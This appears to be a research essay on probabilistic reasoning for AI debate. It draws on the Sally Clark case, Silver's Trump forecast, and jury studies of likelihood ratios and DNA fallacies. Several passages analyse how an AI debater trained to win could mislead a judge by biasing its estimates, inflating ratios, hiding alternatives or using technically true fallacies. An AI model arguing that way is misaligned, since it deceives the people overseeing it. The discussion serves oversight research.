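Even a correct probability of two SIDS deaths would have had to be compared with the probability of two murders. To show this, Dawid applied Meadow's method to murder. Of 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were later classified as murdered in their first year. Squaring that rate gives a chance of about 1 in 2.2 billion that two babies in one family would both be murdered. Anyone who ruled out SIDS because 1 in 73 million is tiny would have to rule out murder as well.

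The probability of two SIDS deaths must be compared with the probability of two murders. Dawid illustrated the correct calculation with invented figures. If two SIDS deaths happen in 1 in 5 million families and two murders in 1 in 15 million, then 150 million families would include 30 with two SIDS deaths and 10 with two murders. The prior odds of murder are therefore 1 to 3. If the medical findings are five times as probable after murder as after SIDS, the posterior odds of murder are 5 to 3, a probability of 62.5%.

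That example has only two possible causes, and the undisclosed test results pointed to infection. We can extend it by supposing that another 20 families lose two babies to infection, and that infection produces the medical findings as often as murder does:

| Cause of both deaths | Families | Chance of the medical findings | Expected families with the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIDS | 30 | 1 in 100 | 0.3 |
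| Murder | 10 | 1 in 20 | 0.5 |
| Infection | 20 | 1 in 20 | 1.0 |

The probability of murder is now 0.5/1.8, or 28%. The ratio of 5 and the prior odds between murder and SIDS are both still correct. The 62.5% was wrong only because the calculation left out other causes. An AI debate between two assigned answers could have the same problem, because neither debater gains much by mentioning a third answer.

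A conjunctive chain can leave out other routes to the same outcome. For example, suppose a traveller can get home tonight by making three train connections, each with a 70% chance of working. Multiplying these gives a 34% chance of getting home by train. But if the traveller could also catch a bus or get a lift from a friend, each with an independent 20% chance, the probability of getting home is 1 − 0.66 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58%. A debater who multiplies only the train connections would therefore underestimate the traveller's chance of getting home.

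### Small errors that compound

If each of six steps has a 90% chance of succeeding, the chance that all six succeed is 53%. At 80% each, it is 26%. Two reasonable people could disagree about whether a step deserves 80% or 90%, yet that choice decides whether the conclusion is more likely than not.

Errors in an evidence chain grow in a similar way. A debater trained to win has a reason to make every error in its own favour. If it overstates six likelihood ratios by a factor of 1.5 each, the product is too high by a factor of about 11. Honest errors of the same size would partly cancel if they were independent and equally likely to go either way, and the product would typically be off by a factor of about 2.7.

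A chain can also mislead by giving a little weight to each of several irrelevant items. The prosecution in the Clark case listed seven similarities between the two deaths, including that the babies were close in age and that Clark had been alone with each of them. The Court of Appeal thought that only two of the seven, both concerning signs of physical harm, could point to guilt. If the prosecutor had claimed a modest likelihood ratio of 1.5 for each of the other five, those five together would have multiplied the odds of murder by 7.6.

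Multiplying an uncertain number by itself is worse than multiplying two independent estimates, because it squares any error. Dawid estimated, with some guesswork about the underlying data, that the true SIDS rate for families like Clark's could plausibly be about three times the quoted rate. Squaring the higher rate gives about 1 in 9 million, before allowing for any connection between the deaths.

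An opponent in a timed debate may not be able to challenge every small exaggeration. This problem resembles an obfuscated argument, whose steps are so numerous or so difficult that neither debater can find the flaw.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy* describes how Silver reached that number. He listed six stages Trump would have to get through: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%.

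By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets, where people bet on future events, implied about 75%. Trump won the nomination.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the forecast as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people split an event into stages, give each a probability, and multiply the probabilities until the event looks very unlikely. He thinks they make three main errors.

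Forecasters often forget that each probability in a chain should assume success at all the earlier stages. Suppose there is a 50% chance that bus drivers will strike for a whole week, and the buses will otherwise run every day. The chance that they run on any one day is 50%, and multiplying the chances for Monday to Friday gives about a 3% chance that they run on all five days. The right answer is 50%, because if the buses run on Monday there is no strike and they will run on the other days too. Similarly, a candidate who has survived four difficult stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought. Yudkowsky says that even people who know this rarely adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one.

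They also leave out other ways the claim could come true, though Yudkowsky didn't think this had much to do with Silver's error. Finally, people tend to avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. If a claim is 80% likely and someone divides it into ten necessary steps, the steps have to average almost 98%. A judge who gives each step 90%, thinking that is safely high, will end up at 35%. Someone who wants the claim to look doubtful can therefore keep adding steps and let the judge choose the probabilities.

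Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was too low, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but Silver did come to think it was. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as saying that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. He could have reached a figure in that range by multiplying, since six stages at 70% each give 12%. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that he admitted the early forecasts didn't come from a statistical model. More recently, in *How Trump conquered the Republican Party*, Silver attributed the mistake to a story he had taken from the 2012 election, in which insurgent candidates rose in the polls but couldn't survive scrutiny. A belief like that would lower the estimates for several stages at once, so the errors would compound instead of cancelling.

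### In defence of multiplying

The product rule itself is always true if each step takes account of the ones before it:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The dispute is about whether people can estimate the terms on the right well enough. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the preservation of dead people at low temperatures, would let anyone be revived. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his probabilities were already conditional. For example, he gave a low probability to the risk that simulating a preserved person would cost too much, because a world that had reached that step would probably have very cheap computers. He agreed that the earlier steps are hard to imagine vividly enough, and that this is a reason to trust the result less.

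Kaufman also argued that listing the steps corrects the planning fallacy, people's tendency to be too optimistic about their plans. Each step towards opening the bridge by June looked likely, but their probabilities multiplied to only about 50%. Kaufman pointed out that businesses often estimate what share of potential customers will buy something by multiplying the shares who get through each step, and that this works much better than guessing the overall share. But businesses can measure those shares from past customers, which isn't possible for a one-off political event or for many questions in an AI debate.

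In a comment quoted under Yudkowsky's post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters multiplied the probabilities of stages "all the time". This is one anecdote, but Yudkowsky's case against the method also rests on very few examples. Kaufman noted that finding out whether the method usually helps would take many more examples.

### Long lists of alternatives

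A debater can also make an event look too likely by listing many ways it could happen. Suppose a debater argues that the bridge will open late and lists ten possible causes of delay. The judge gives each a 10% chance, which seems suitably low. Adding them gives 100%, which would be right only if no two could happen together. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But if each cause really has a 2% chance, the correct answer is about 18%.

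Listing possible failures is the same calculation as a conjunctive chain. Six necessary steps with a 90% chance of success each are equivalent to six possible failures with a 10% chance each. In the first version of his cryonics estimate, Kaufman included so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He later revised the estimate. Judges could ask for the total probability before they see the list, and then ask the debater to explain any large change.

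### How people judge compound events without multiplying

People who don't multiply tend to make the opposite mistake from the multiple-stage fallacy. Bar-Hillel, in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a combination of events. Their choices suggested that they judged a combination by the probability of its parts. They therefore overestimated the chance that several events would all happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. Seven independent events with a 90% chance each feel like a good bet, but all seven happen only 48% of the time. Beyth-Marom, in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (1981), investigated the same tendency with repeated and one-off events and concluded that people use different strategies in different settings.

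Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) later measured the size of the error in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*. Twenty-nine students watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes until they had a good idea of what each box contained, then estimated the chance of drawing particular marbles from two boxes at once. Their estimates were too high by 18 percentage points on average. After a second round of draws, they were better at ranking the combinations from least to most likely, but their estimates were still 17 points too high.

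For most of the students, a weighted average that favoured the less likely event predicted the answers better than multiplication did. With probabilities of 50% and 80%, for example, giving the lower one 80% of the weight produces 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80%, or 56%, while multiplying them gives the correct answer, 40%. In a second experiment, memory aids for the individual probabilities reduced the overestimation, and more of the participants' answers fitted multiplication. This is some of the most direct evidence that a debater's explicit numbers could help a judge, although these numbers were accurate and nobody was using them to persuade.

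People make similar mistakes about real events. Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, asked 39 people about pairs of possible future events. On average, they gave a 47% chance that the United States would sign the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, and a 42% chance that global temperatures would reach a point of no return within a century. They gave a 44% chance that both would happen, but two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is on its own. People made the same kind of error when they answered in phrases such as "highly improbable", so keeping numbers out of a debate wouldn't protect a judge from it.

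Explicitly multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps corrects how a judge combines them, but not the judge's estimate of each one. Suppose an argument has six steps, each with a 90% chance of being true given the ones before, so that the conclusion has a 53% chance. A judge who averages the steps will give the conclusion a 90% chance, which is 37 points too high. If the opponent has persuaded a judge to give each step only 80%, multiplying will produce 26%, which is 27 points too low.

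## Do lay people give a stated likelihood ratio its proper weight?

A likelihood ratio helps a judge only if the judge updates by roughly the right amount. Forensic scientists have the same worry when they testify to juries, and psychologists have studied how people respond to likelihood ratios for about thirty years. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 papers that gave people numerical likelihood ratios for forensic evidence such as DNA, fingerprints and shoeprints. The participants included students, members of the public, former jurors and criminal justice professionals. On average, they gave strong evidence far less weight than Bayes' rule requires.

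### Measuring the weight people give

Researchers usually ask participants for the odds or probability of a hypothesis, tell them the likelihood ratio, and then ask again. Dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds gives the effective likelihood ratio, which is the weight the participant gave the evidence.

Suppose a participant starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a suspect left a shoeprint, a probability of 20%. An expert testifies to a likelihood ratio of 30, and the participant moves to odds of 3 to 2, or 60%. The effective likelihood ratio is the new odds divided by the starting odds, 1.5/0.25, or 6. Someone who applied the full 30 would have reached odds of 30 to 4, or about 88%.

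Morrison and colleagues use two main tests. People are sensitive if stronger evidence moves them more than weaker evidence does. They are orthodox if they update by Bayes' rule, so that their effective ratio is close to the one they heard. Sensitivity is much easier to achieve. A person who treats a ratio of 100 as 3 and a ratio of 1 million as 6 is sensitive but far from orthodox.

When people start at even odds, their answers don't reveal whether they used the likelihood ratio correctly. Someone who starts at 1 to 1, hears a ratio of 30 and answers 30 to 1 may have multiplied correctly, or may have repeated the expert's number without considering prior odds. Such ambiguous answers were common in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* (Thompson, Grady and Morrison, 2025), in which people watched videos of an expert testifying about a voice recording.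 Excluding the ambiguous cases, only 9 of 504 participants had an effective ratio (their final odds divided by their starting odds) that matched the one they heard.

### How far people fall short

Nine of the 17 papers tested orthodoxy. In eight of them, the average effective ratio was weaker than the ratio the expert gave, and usually much weaker. When the expert gave a ratio of 1 million, the median effective ratio was often below 10. The possible exception was a pilot study that used different scales for its questions before and after the evidence, and Morrison and colleagues couldn't work out how its effective ratios were calculated.

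Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 99 (a probability of 1%) should move to odds of about 10,000 to 1 (99.99%) when given a likelihood ratio of 1 million. With an effective ratio of 10, they reach only 10 to 99 (about 9%) and still think the hypothesis is probably false.

The table applies median effects from several studies in the review to the same starting odds:

| Ratio the expert gave | Median effective ratio | Correct probability | Probability after the effective ratio |
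|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.5 to 9 | 20% | 4% to 8% |
| 100 | Below 10 | 50% | Below about 9% |
| At least 4,000 | 7 | About 98% or more | 7% |
| 1 million | Often below 10 | 99.99% | Often below about 9% |

The third row comes from a 2005 study by Nance and Morris. The review gives that study's ratio as 4,000 in one place and 40,000 in another, but the conclusion is the same either way. The rows differ in the case and in how people were asked, so they don't show exactly how the effect changes with the size of the ratio. In the experiments by Thompson and colleagues, people who started with lower odds tended to have higher effective ratios, so someone who actually began at 1 to 99 might move further than the last column shows.

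The effective ratios in most of these studies varied widely from person to person, and a small share of people changed their estimates in the wrong direction. A single judge in an AI debate could therefore respond quite differently from the median person.

### Numbers and words

The studies compared three ways an expert can express the same evidence. The first is a likelihood ratio, such as 100. The second is a random match probability, such as 1 in 100, which is the chance that a person picked at random would match. These two figures are equivalent if the true source is certain to match. The third is a phrase from a standard scale, such as "moderately strong support".

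None of the three formats was consistently closer to Bayes' rule. In one 2021 experiment, the same people judged evidence in all three, each meant to represent a ratio of 100, and the median effective ratio was below 10 for each format. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, also found that numbers and phrases changed people's beliefs by reasonably similar amounts.

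The result was different for weak evidence. A ratio of 4.5 made people slightly more confident that the defendant was guilty, but the corresponding phrase, "weak or limited" support, made them less confident. More than half of the participants reacted this way, according to Perkins in *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*. When people are told that a piece of evidence gives only weak support, they may infer that the case is poor. A debater with many weak but genuine clues might therefore do better to state their ratios than to call them weak.

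These are some of the closest comparisons we have between a debater who uses numbers and one who uses words. They suggest that, for a single strong item of evidence, the choice may not change the judge's belief much. But the phrases came from a fixed scale that forensic scientists use, and an AI debater arguing in words would also explain why the evidence matters.

### A possible step between 100 and 450

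Eleven papers tested whether lay people respond more strongly to larger likelihood ratios, and most found that they do. But all but two of those papers compared only two ratios, usually far apart, such as 50 and 5 million. The results therefore show that people distinguish fairly weak evidence from very strong evidence, but not that their beliefs rise steadily in between.

Martire and colleagues compared likelihood ratios of 4.5, 450 and 495,000. In their first experiment, 494 people read a summary of a theft trial in which an expert gave evidence about a shoeprint. When the expert stated the ratio as a number, the median effect of the evidence was larger at 450 than at 4.5, but no larger at 495,000 than at 450, although the evidence was 1,100 times as strong.

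Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen (2022), in *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence*, tested five likelihood ratios (5, 55, 550, 5,500 and 550,000). Participants read about a murder and a fingerprint on the victim's windowsill, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the print was the defendant's and that he was guilty. Each person saw only one strength of evidence. As Morrison and colleagues read the results, the average ratings were about the same for 5 and 55, and the three larger ratios produced higher ratings that were about the same as each other. Inattention probably doesn't explain this, because 92% of the people who saw a likelihood ratio could correctly identify it afterwards.

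A third result fits the same pattern. *Does DNA evidence in the form of a likelihood ratio...* (Ribeiro, Tangen and McKimmie, 2020) used a ratio of 5,500 in one experiment and 5,500,000 in another. The review found no sign that the larger ratio had more effect.

From these results, Morrison and colleagues conjecture that people start to treat a likelihood ratio as strong at a threshold somewhere between 100 and 450, and that differences between ratios on the same side of the threshold have little effect. Nobody has tested this directly. The review recommends an experiment with at least two ratios on each side of the supposed threshold.

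There are reasons to doubt that ratings follow a step, with two flat stretches and a jump between them. Ribeiro and colleagues described ratings of whether the print was the defendant's as rising linearly with the ratio, but their test can't distinguish a linear rise from a step, since both produce an upward trend. They found no reliable effect of the ratio's size on ratings of guilt. A 1996 study by Koehler found no difference between ratios of 100 and 1,000, which should fall on opposite sides of the step.

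The flat stretch at the top may also be partly due to the rating scale. Someone who starts at even odds should reach 99.8% after a ratio of 550 and 99.9998% after a ratio of 550,000, and both round to 100 on a scale from 0 to 100. The scale can't explain all of it, because people who saw ratios gave an average rating of only 77 for whether the print was the defendant's. Martire and colleagues also asked for odds, which have no upper limit, and their results levelled off too.

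The flat stretch at low ratios is harder to explain by the limits of the scale. From even odds, a ratio of 5 should lead to a probability of 83% and a ratio of 55 to 98%, a difference the scale could easily show. But the evidence for this part of the conjecture comes mostly from one experiment.

People can usually tell which of two large likelihood ratios is stronger if they see them together. In a 2018 study in the review, participants chose between statements based on ratios of 100,000 and 10 million, both far above the supposed step, and generally recognised the difference. A debate judge would often see both sides' numbers together too, but might recognise that one ratio is larger without giving it proportionally more weight.

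### Limits of the answer scale

Some of the apparent underweighting comes from how researchers ask the question. If people can answer only in whole percentages from 1 to 99, their odds can move at most from 1:99 to 99:1. That is an effective ratio of 99 × 99, or 9,801, so nobody could show that they had given a ratio of 1 million its full weight. Someone who starts at 50% can't show an effective ratio above 99.

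This limit doesn't explain medians below 10. Starting from 50%, an effective ratio of 10 leads to 91%, which leaves room for a higher answer. Removing the limit doesn't solve the problem either. In *Lay understanding of forensic statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015), people who wrote down odds had a median effective ratio of only 1.5, while those who chose from a list with options spaced by factors of ten treated the evidence as worth roughly 10 to 100. People seem reluctant to write large numbers, but Morrison and colleagues suspect that those who used the list picked a position on it and would have picked the same one if the numbers had been different.

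The size of the shortfall therefore depends heavily on the question, and a figure such as 7 is not a constant of human psychology. The direction is more consistent, since nearly every method in the review produced an average ratio below the one people heard.

### Questions about guilt

In seven of the papers, the expert's ratio was about who left a trace, but the researchers asked participants about guilt. The right answers to those two questions can be very different.

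Suppose a fingerprint in a burgled house matches a neighbour, and the match is 1 million times more probable if the print is his than if it is someone else's. Suppose also that the burglar was certain to leave a print, and that the neighbour sometimes visits, so there is a 10% chance he would have left one even if innocent. The match is then only about ten times more probable if he is guilty than if he is innocent. A juror who multiplied the odds of guilt by 10 would be right, but a researcher who expected the juror to multiply them by 1 million would wrongly record a huge error.

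This probably explains only part of the gap. Participants in the 2021 comparison of three formats and in the experiments with videoed testimony were asked about the source of the trace. Effective ratios were still usually too low in both.

A debate can avoid the problem if each ratio compares the two answers the judge has to choose between. In the example of the crashed service, the ratio of 5 for the error log compared the update with the hardware as the cause of the crash. If a debater instead gave a ratio for whether the log was authentic, the judge would still have to work out what an authentic log implied about the cause.

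### Reasonable distrust

A juror may fully understand a likelihood ratio and still not believe it, because laboratories can mix up samples and experts can exaggerate. The stated ratio often covers only the risk of a coincidental match, so a juror who allows for other errors should give the evidence less weight than the ratio implies.

Let m be the random match probability and e the chance that an error would produce a false match when there was no coincidental one. If the true source is certain to match, the likelihood ratio of the reported match is:

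1 / (m + e(1 − m))

With a 1% chance of error, a stated likelihood ratio of 4.5 should count as about 4.3, a ratio of 450 as about 82, and a ratio of 495,000 as about 100. Once coincidence is much less likely than error, making it even rarer adds little weight to the evidence. A sensible juror could therefore respond much as people did in the three-level experiment, distinguishing sharply between the first two ratios but hardly at all between the last two. The same juror should still count a ratio of 55 as about 36 and a ratio of 5 as about 4.8, so allowing for error doesn't explain why people treated those two alike.

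People seem to take trust into account. Thompson and colleagues asked participants whether the expert was qualified, credible, trustworthy and unbiased, and whether the methods were valid. Those who thought better of the testimony had higher effective likelihood ratios. In *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?*, Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson (2013) used DNA evidence with a random match probability of 1 in a trillion. They found that people's judgments were broadly consistent with Bayes' rule, but that people overvalued the evidence when a laboratory error was likely.

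However, distrust would bring a ratio of 1 million below 10 only if the juror thought that an error would falsely incriminate an innocent person at least one time in ten. When Thompson and Newman asked people to estimate such risks, the estimates justified a median ratio of about 98, far more than the 1.5 implied by their answers about odds.

Morrison and colleagues suggest separating poor understanding from distrust by asking each participant both what they now believe and what they would believe if they applied Bayes' rule to the expert's ratio. Someone who applied the rule correctly but reported a lower actual belief would understand the ratio but distrust it. Until researchers do this, we can't tell from the low effective ratios how much of the problem is poor understanding.

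### Discounting in a debate

A judge who discounts every large likelihood ratio is harder to mislead with an inflated ratio, but also learns less from an accurate one. Suppose the prior odds are even, and the honest debater's evidence has a ratio of 10,000 while the dishonest debater's has a ratio of 100. If both state their ratios accurately, the judge should favour the truth by 100 to 1, but a judge who treats each ratio as 7 ends up at even odds.

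Now suppose the dishonest debater claims a likelihood ratio of 1 million instead of 100. A judge who believed both debaters would favour the falsehood by 100 to 1, while the discounting judge would still be at even odds. Discounting prevents a serious error here, but it doesn't help the judge find the truth in either debate.

Judges have good reason to discount an AI debater's numbers, because language models are overconfident about their own side of a debate. The size of the discount should depend on how much each debater tends to exaggerate and how well it defends its number against the opponent's questions. The experiments don't show whether people would adjust this way, because they generally tested one expert's figure rather than competing figures from two experts.

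If the step is real, exaggerating a ratio from 60 to 600 could lead judges to treat the evidence as strong, while exaggerating it from 600 to 6 million would add almost nothing. Training debaters to win would then favour the smaller exaggeration, which is probably harder for an opponent to expose.

These studies also tested single ratios, so we can't tell from them what happens when a debater multiplies several. The three ratios for the crashed service, 4, 5 and 3, multiply to 60. A fourth item with a ratio of 10 would raise the product to 600, past the supposed step, although no single item comes close to it. The judge might be unmoved by each item alone but impressed by the product, or might discount the product as too good to be true.

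Splitting up the evidence could greatly increase or decrease its effect on the judge. Suppose a debater presents a ratio of 1 million as six independent items with a ratio of 10 each, and the judge treats each ratio as 3. If the judge multiplies them, the six items count as 729, much more than the median effect of a single ratio of 1 million in many of the experiments. If the judge averages them, as people tend to do with the probabilities of combined events, the six items count as only 3.

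A debater can also combine the likelihood ratio with prior odds for the judge and say that the update is 87% likely to have caused the crash. Participants in the likelihood-ratio experiments had to do this step themselves, using their own prior odds, and many may have made their mistakes there. A judge who hears the final probability can skip the step, but may accept the debater's prior odds without noticing.

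## What mistakes do jurors make with DNA statistics and likelihood ratios?

On average, people give strong forensic evidence too little weight, but individuals err in both directions. Some take a rare DNA match as near-proof that the suspect left the sample, while others dismiss the same match because someone else could have matched too. People also sometimes read weak support for one side as support for the other. The expert's number may also be misleading, because it often leaves out the risk of a laboratory error.

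### The prosecutor's fallacy

Suppose a random person has a 1 in 1 million chance of matching the DNA profile from a crime sample (the random match probability), and anyone in a region of 10 million people could have left the sample. About ten people will match by coincidence, in addition to the person who left it. If the police know nothing else about a matching suspect, the chance that he left the sample is about 1 in 11, or 9%.

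Jurors commit the prosecutor's fallacy when they read the 1 in 1 million match probability as the chance that the suspect didn't leave the sample, and conclude that he almost certainly did. They make the same mistake with a likelihood ratio when they read it as the posterior odds. Here the ratio is 1 million to 1, but the prior odds are about 1 to 10 million, so the posterior odds are only about 1 to 10. If other evidence had already narrowed the search to 100 equally likely people, the same match would raise the probability to about 99.99%, so jurors can't work out the probability from the match alone.

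Even experts confuse the two claims because they sound so similar. *On Conveying the Probative Value of DNA Evidence* (Koehler, 1996) describes a Texas paternity case in which the director of a DNA laboratory reported a likelihood ratio of 14,961. He told the court that, given the evidence, the defendant was 14,961 times more likely than a random man to be the father. He had actually calculated how much more probable the evidence was if the defendant was the father than if a random man was.

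An Australian trial judge made the same mistake in R v Keir, a case described in *Does DNA evidence in the form of a likelihood ratio...* (Ribeiro, Tangen and McKimmie, 2020). An expert testified that the DNA profile of some bone fragments was 660,000 times more likely if the bone came from a child of a missing woman's parents than if it came from a child of two random people. The judge told the jury that there was a 660,000 to 1 chance that the bones were hers. An appeal court ordered a new trial.

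In an AI debate, the fallacy does no harm when the prior odds are even, because the posterior odds then equal the likelihood ratio. Judges could make this mistake in every debate of an experiment where each answer is correct half the time, and still do well. But they would overestimate the probability of an answer that was much less likely to begin with. In the example of the crashed online service, the prior odds that the software update was the cause were 1 to 9, and the evidence had a combined likelihood ratio of 60. A judge who took 60 as the posterior odds would give the update a 98% chance of being the cause, instead of 87%.

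### The defence attorney's fallacy

The defence attorney's fallacy treats a match as worthless because other people would match too. In the region of 10 million people, a defence lawyer could truthfully say that about ten innocent people share the suspect's profile. But the match has narrowed the candidates from 10 million to about 11, including the suspect. It makes the odds that he left the sample a million times higher, though it doesn't prove that he did.

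A debater could use this fallacy without stating anything false. Of every 100 crashes like the one in the example, updates cause 10 and hardware faults cause 90. The error log names a changed file in 5 of the update crashes and 9 of the hardware crashes. The debater who blames the hardware can correctly say that hardware faults cause 9 of the 14 crashes with such a log entry. A judge might then ignore the log, even though it raises the probability that the update was to blame from 10% to 36%. If the judge dismissed the other two clues in the same way, the judge's estimate would stay at 10%.

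### Accepting a fallacious statement

Thompson and Newman tested how readily people accept both fallacies. They recruited 541 people online in the United States to read about a man accused of sexual assault. The victim couldn't identify him, he didn't fit her first description of the attacker, and he had a plausible alibi. When first asked for a verdict, assuming forensic tests had been inconclusive, only 3.6% of participants voted guilty. They then had to suppose that an expert had linked him to the victim's bathroom, either by DNA on a tap or by a shoeprint on the freshly waxed floor.

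The expert described this evidence in one of three formats: a random match probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1 million, a likelihood ratio of 100 or 1 million, or the words "moderate support" or "very strong support". Under cross-examination, he admitted that his assessment covered only the risk of a coincidental match, and that a laboratory error or planted evidence could also incriminate an innocent person.

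Participants then judged whether several statements interpreted the testimony correctly. Two of these contained the prosecutor's fallacy, such as the claim that there was only one chance in a hundred that the DNA came from anyone else. At least one of the two was accepted by 86% of people who had heard a likelihood ratio, 78% of those who had heard a match probability, and 26% of those who had heard words instead of numbers. Participants nevertheless rated their own understanding at about 6 out of 7.

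About half (49%) accepted a statement of the defence attorney's fallacy, that the evidence had little value because many other people or shoes could have left the trace. The share was 61% for the moderate evidence and 35% for the very strong evidence. Some may have meant only that the evidence wasn't enough to convict, which is a reasonable view of a 1 in 100 match.

The fallacies that people accepted were closely related to their verdicts:

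| Fallacies accepted | Participants | Voted guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor's only | 192 | 32% |
| Defence attorney's only | 97 | 3% |
| Both | 152 | 5% |
| Neither | 66 | 15% |

This doesn't prove that the fallacies changed anyone's verdict, because people who already thought the man was guilty may have preferred the statement that made him look guilty. The low conviction rate among people who accepted both fallacies is more interesting for debate, because a debate judge would often hear both, one from each side. Thompson and Newman note that earlier research also found the defence attorney's fallacy more influential among people who consider both.

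The type of evidence also mattered. After the DNA evidence, 24% of participants voted guilty, compared with 10% after the shoeprint, although the expert gave the same figures for both. When participants rated the chance of guilt on a scale where each step was a factor of ten, they gave the DNA roughly the weight that their own estimates of the risk of a false match justified, but gave the shoeprint much less. Thompson and Newman suspect that people also consider how credible a type of evidence seems, given what they already believe about forensic science. If so, a judge might give little weight to a debater's accurate likelihood ratio for an unfamiliar technical test.

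### Making the mistake unprompted

People commit the prosecutor's fallacy much less often when nobody states it for them. In a 2002 study by Nance and Morris, which Morrison and colleagues describe in their review, some participants heard a match probability of 1 in 25, or 4%. Anyone who mistook this for the chance of innocence would put the chance of guilt at 96%, but only 2% of these participants did. Among participants who heard a likelihood ratio of 25 instead, 8% gave that answer, as did 9% of those who also received a chart for converting prior probabilities into posterior ones. The testimony about the match probability was designed to discourage the fallacy, so the comparison between formats isn't quite fair.

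The difference between 2–9% and 78–86% may come mostly from the task. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, an expert might say that the results were 100 times more likely if the DNA came from the defendant. Participants later read the reverse, that the defendant was 100 times more likely than a random person to be the source. Someone reading quickly could accept this as a paraphrase without using it to reach a conclusion. Participants whose expert had used words instead of numbers had less reason to accept it.

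The 26% therefore doesn't show that words protect people from the fallacy. In a 2021 experiment by Bali and colleagues, also in the review, 84% of people who heard the evidence described in words failed to reject a fallacious statement, compared with 93% of those who heard likelihood ratios and 74% of those who heard match probabilities.

The low rates could also understate the fallacy, because the 96% test misses anyone whom it moved only part of the way, such as to 90%. In the experiments with videoed testimony about a voice recording, 78 of 504 participants (15%) gave final odds equal to the likelihood ratio they had heard, even though they hadn't started from even odds. The fallacy was uncommon there, but only 9 participants updated correctly.

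Koehler compared the formats by giving 256 people a summary of a rape case. The victim was "pretty sure" that the defendant had attacked her, and his DNA matched the semen. One group read that about 1 person in 100 (or 1,000) would have the profile. A second group read the equivalent likelihood ratio. A third read the fallacious claim that the defendant was 100 (or 1,000) times more likely to be the source than not.

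| What participants read | Average probability that he was the source | Voted guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in the population | 65% | 21% |
| Likelihood ratio | 75% | 35% |
| Odds that he was the source | 80% | 41% |

The likelihood ratio and the fallacious version didn't have reliably different effects, and Koehler concluded that people treat likelihood ratios much like posterior odds. But anyone who believed the fallacious version should have answered at least 99%, so both groups were probably discounting the expert's testimony. More clearly, the likelihood ratio persuaded people more than an equivalent frequency. If that held in debates, training debaters to win would teach them to use ratios even when a frequency gave the judge the same information. But Thompson and Newman found no overall difference in verdicts between their formats, so the advantage may be specific to Koehler's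 case or wording.

### Weak evidence that backfires

People show the weak-evidence effect when they become less confident in a hypothesis after hearing evidence that slightly favours it. In a 2014 experiment by Martire and colleagues, an expert presented evidence that slightly favoured the prosecution. When the expert called this "weak or limited" support, 64% of participants treated it as evidence for the defence. Only 13% did so when the expert gave a number instead. Showing participants the whole verbal scale reduced the share who misread the "weak or limited" wording from 64% to 32%.

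The effect may depend on which side the evidence favours. In an earlier experiment by the same group, weak support for the prosecution's hypothesis backfired, but weak support for the defence's hypothesis didn't. The effect also occasionally occurs with stronger evidence. Between 6% and 8% of Thompson and Newman's participants thought guilt less likely after hearing evidence that the expert presented as moderate or very strong. Some of them may not have been paying attention.

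In a debate, the effect could lead a judge to reject a good case made of weak clues. Suppose the prior odds are even and a debater has five independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Together they multiply the odds by 32, which gives a probability of 97%. If the judge hears each clue described as weak support and treats it as a ratio of 0.8, the probability falls to 25%, and every further clue treated this way lowers it more. An opponent could cause this by accurately calling each clue weak. Stating each ratio as 2 might prevent it.

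### Laboratory error

A random match probability measures only the chance of a coincidental match, so a juror who also allows for laboratory error should give a reported match less weight. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match in 1 of every 1,000 comparisons between samples that don't match, the likelihood ratio for a reported match is only about 1,000, even when the random match probability is 1 in 1 million.

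Koehler therefore argues that the evidence in such cases is the report of a match, not the match itself. He and two colleagues examined tests from 1988 to 1994 in which DNA laboratories compared samples from known sources. The laboratories reported false matches at rates from one in several hundred to one in several thousand, which limits the likelihood ratio to the hundreds or thousands. Those rates are decades old and don't describe current laboratories, but the same limit applies wherever errors are much more common than coincidental matches.

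Some DNA experts had testified that false matches were impossible, because a failed test would produce no result. Koehler replied that most errors came from people mislabelling, contaminating or misinterpreting samples, not from failures of the technique. Others objected that an average error rate is little guide to the rate at one particular laboratory. Koehler thought the average for all laboratories was a better guide until a laboratory had a long record of its own. A laboratory that passes ten tests out of ten could easily have an error rate as high as 26%, and one that passes a hundred out of a hundred could have a rate of 3%. The US National Research Council disagreed with Koehler in 1996, saying that nobody could reliably estimate the probability of error in a particular case and that experts shouldn't combine error rates with match probabilities.

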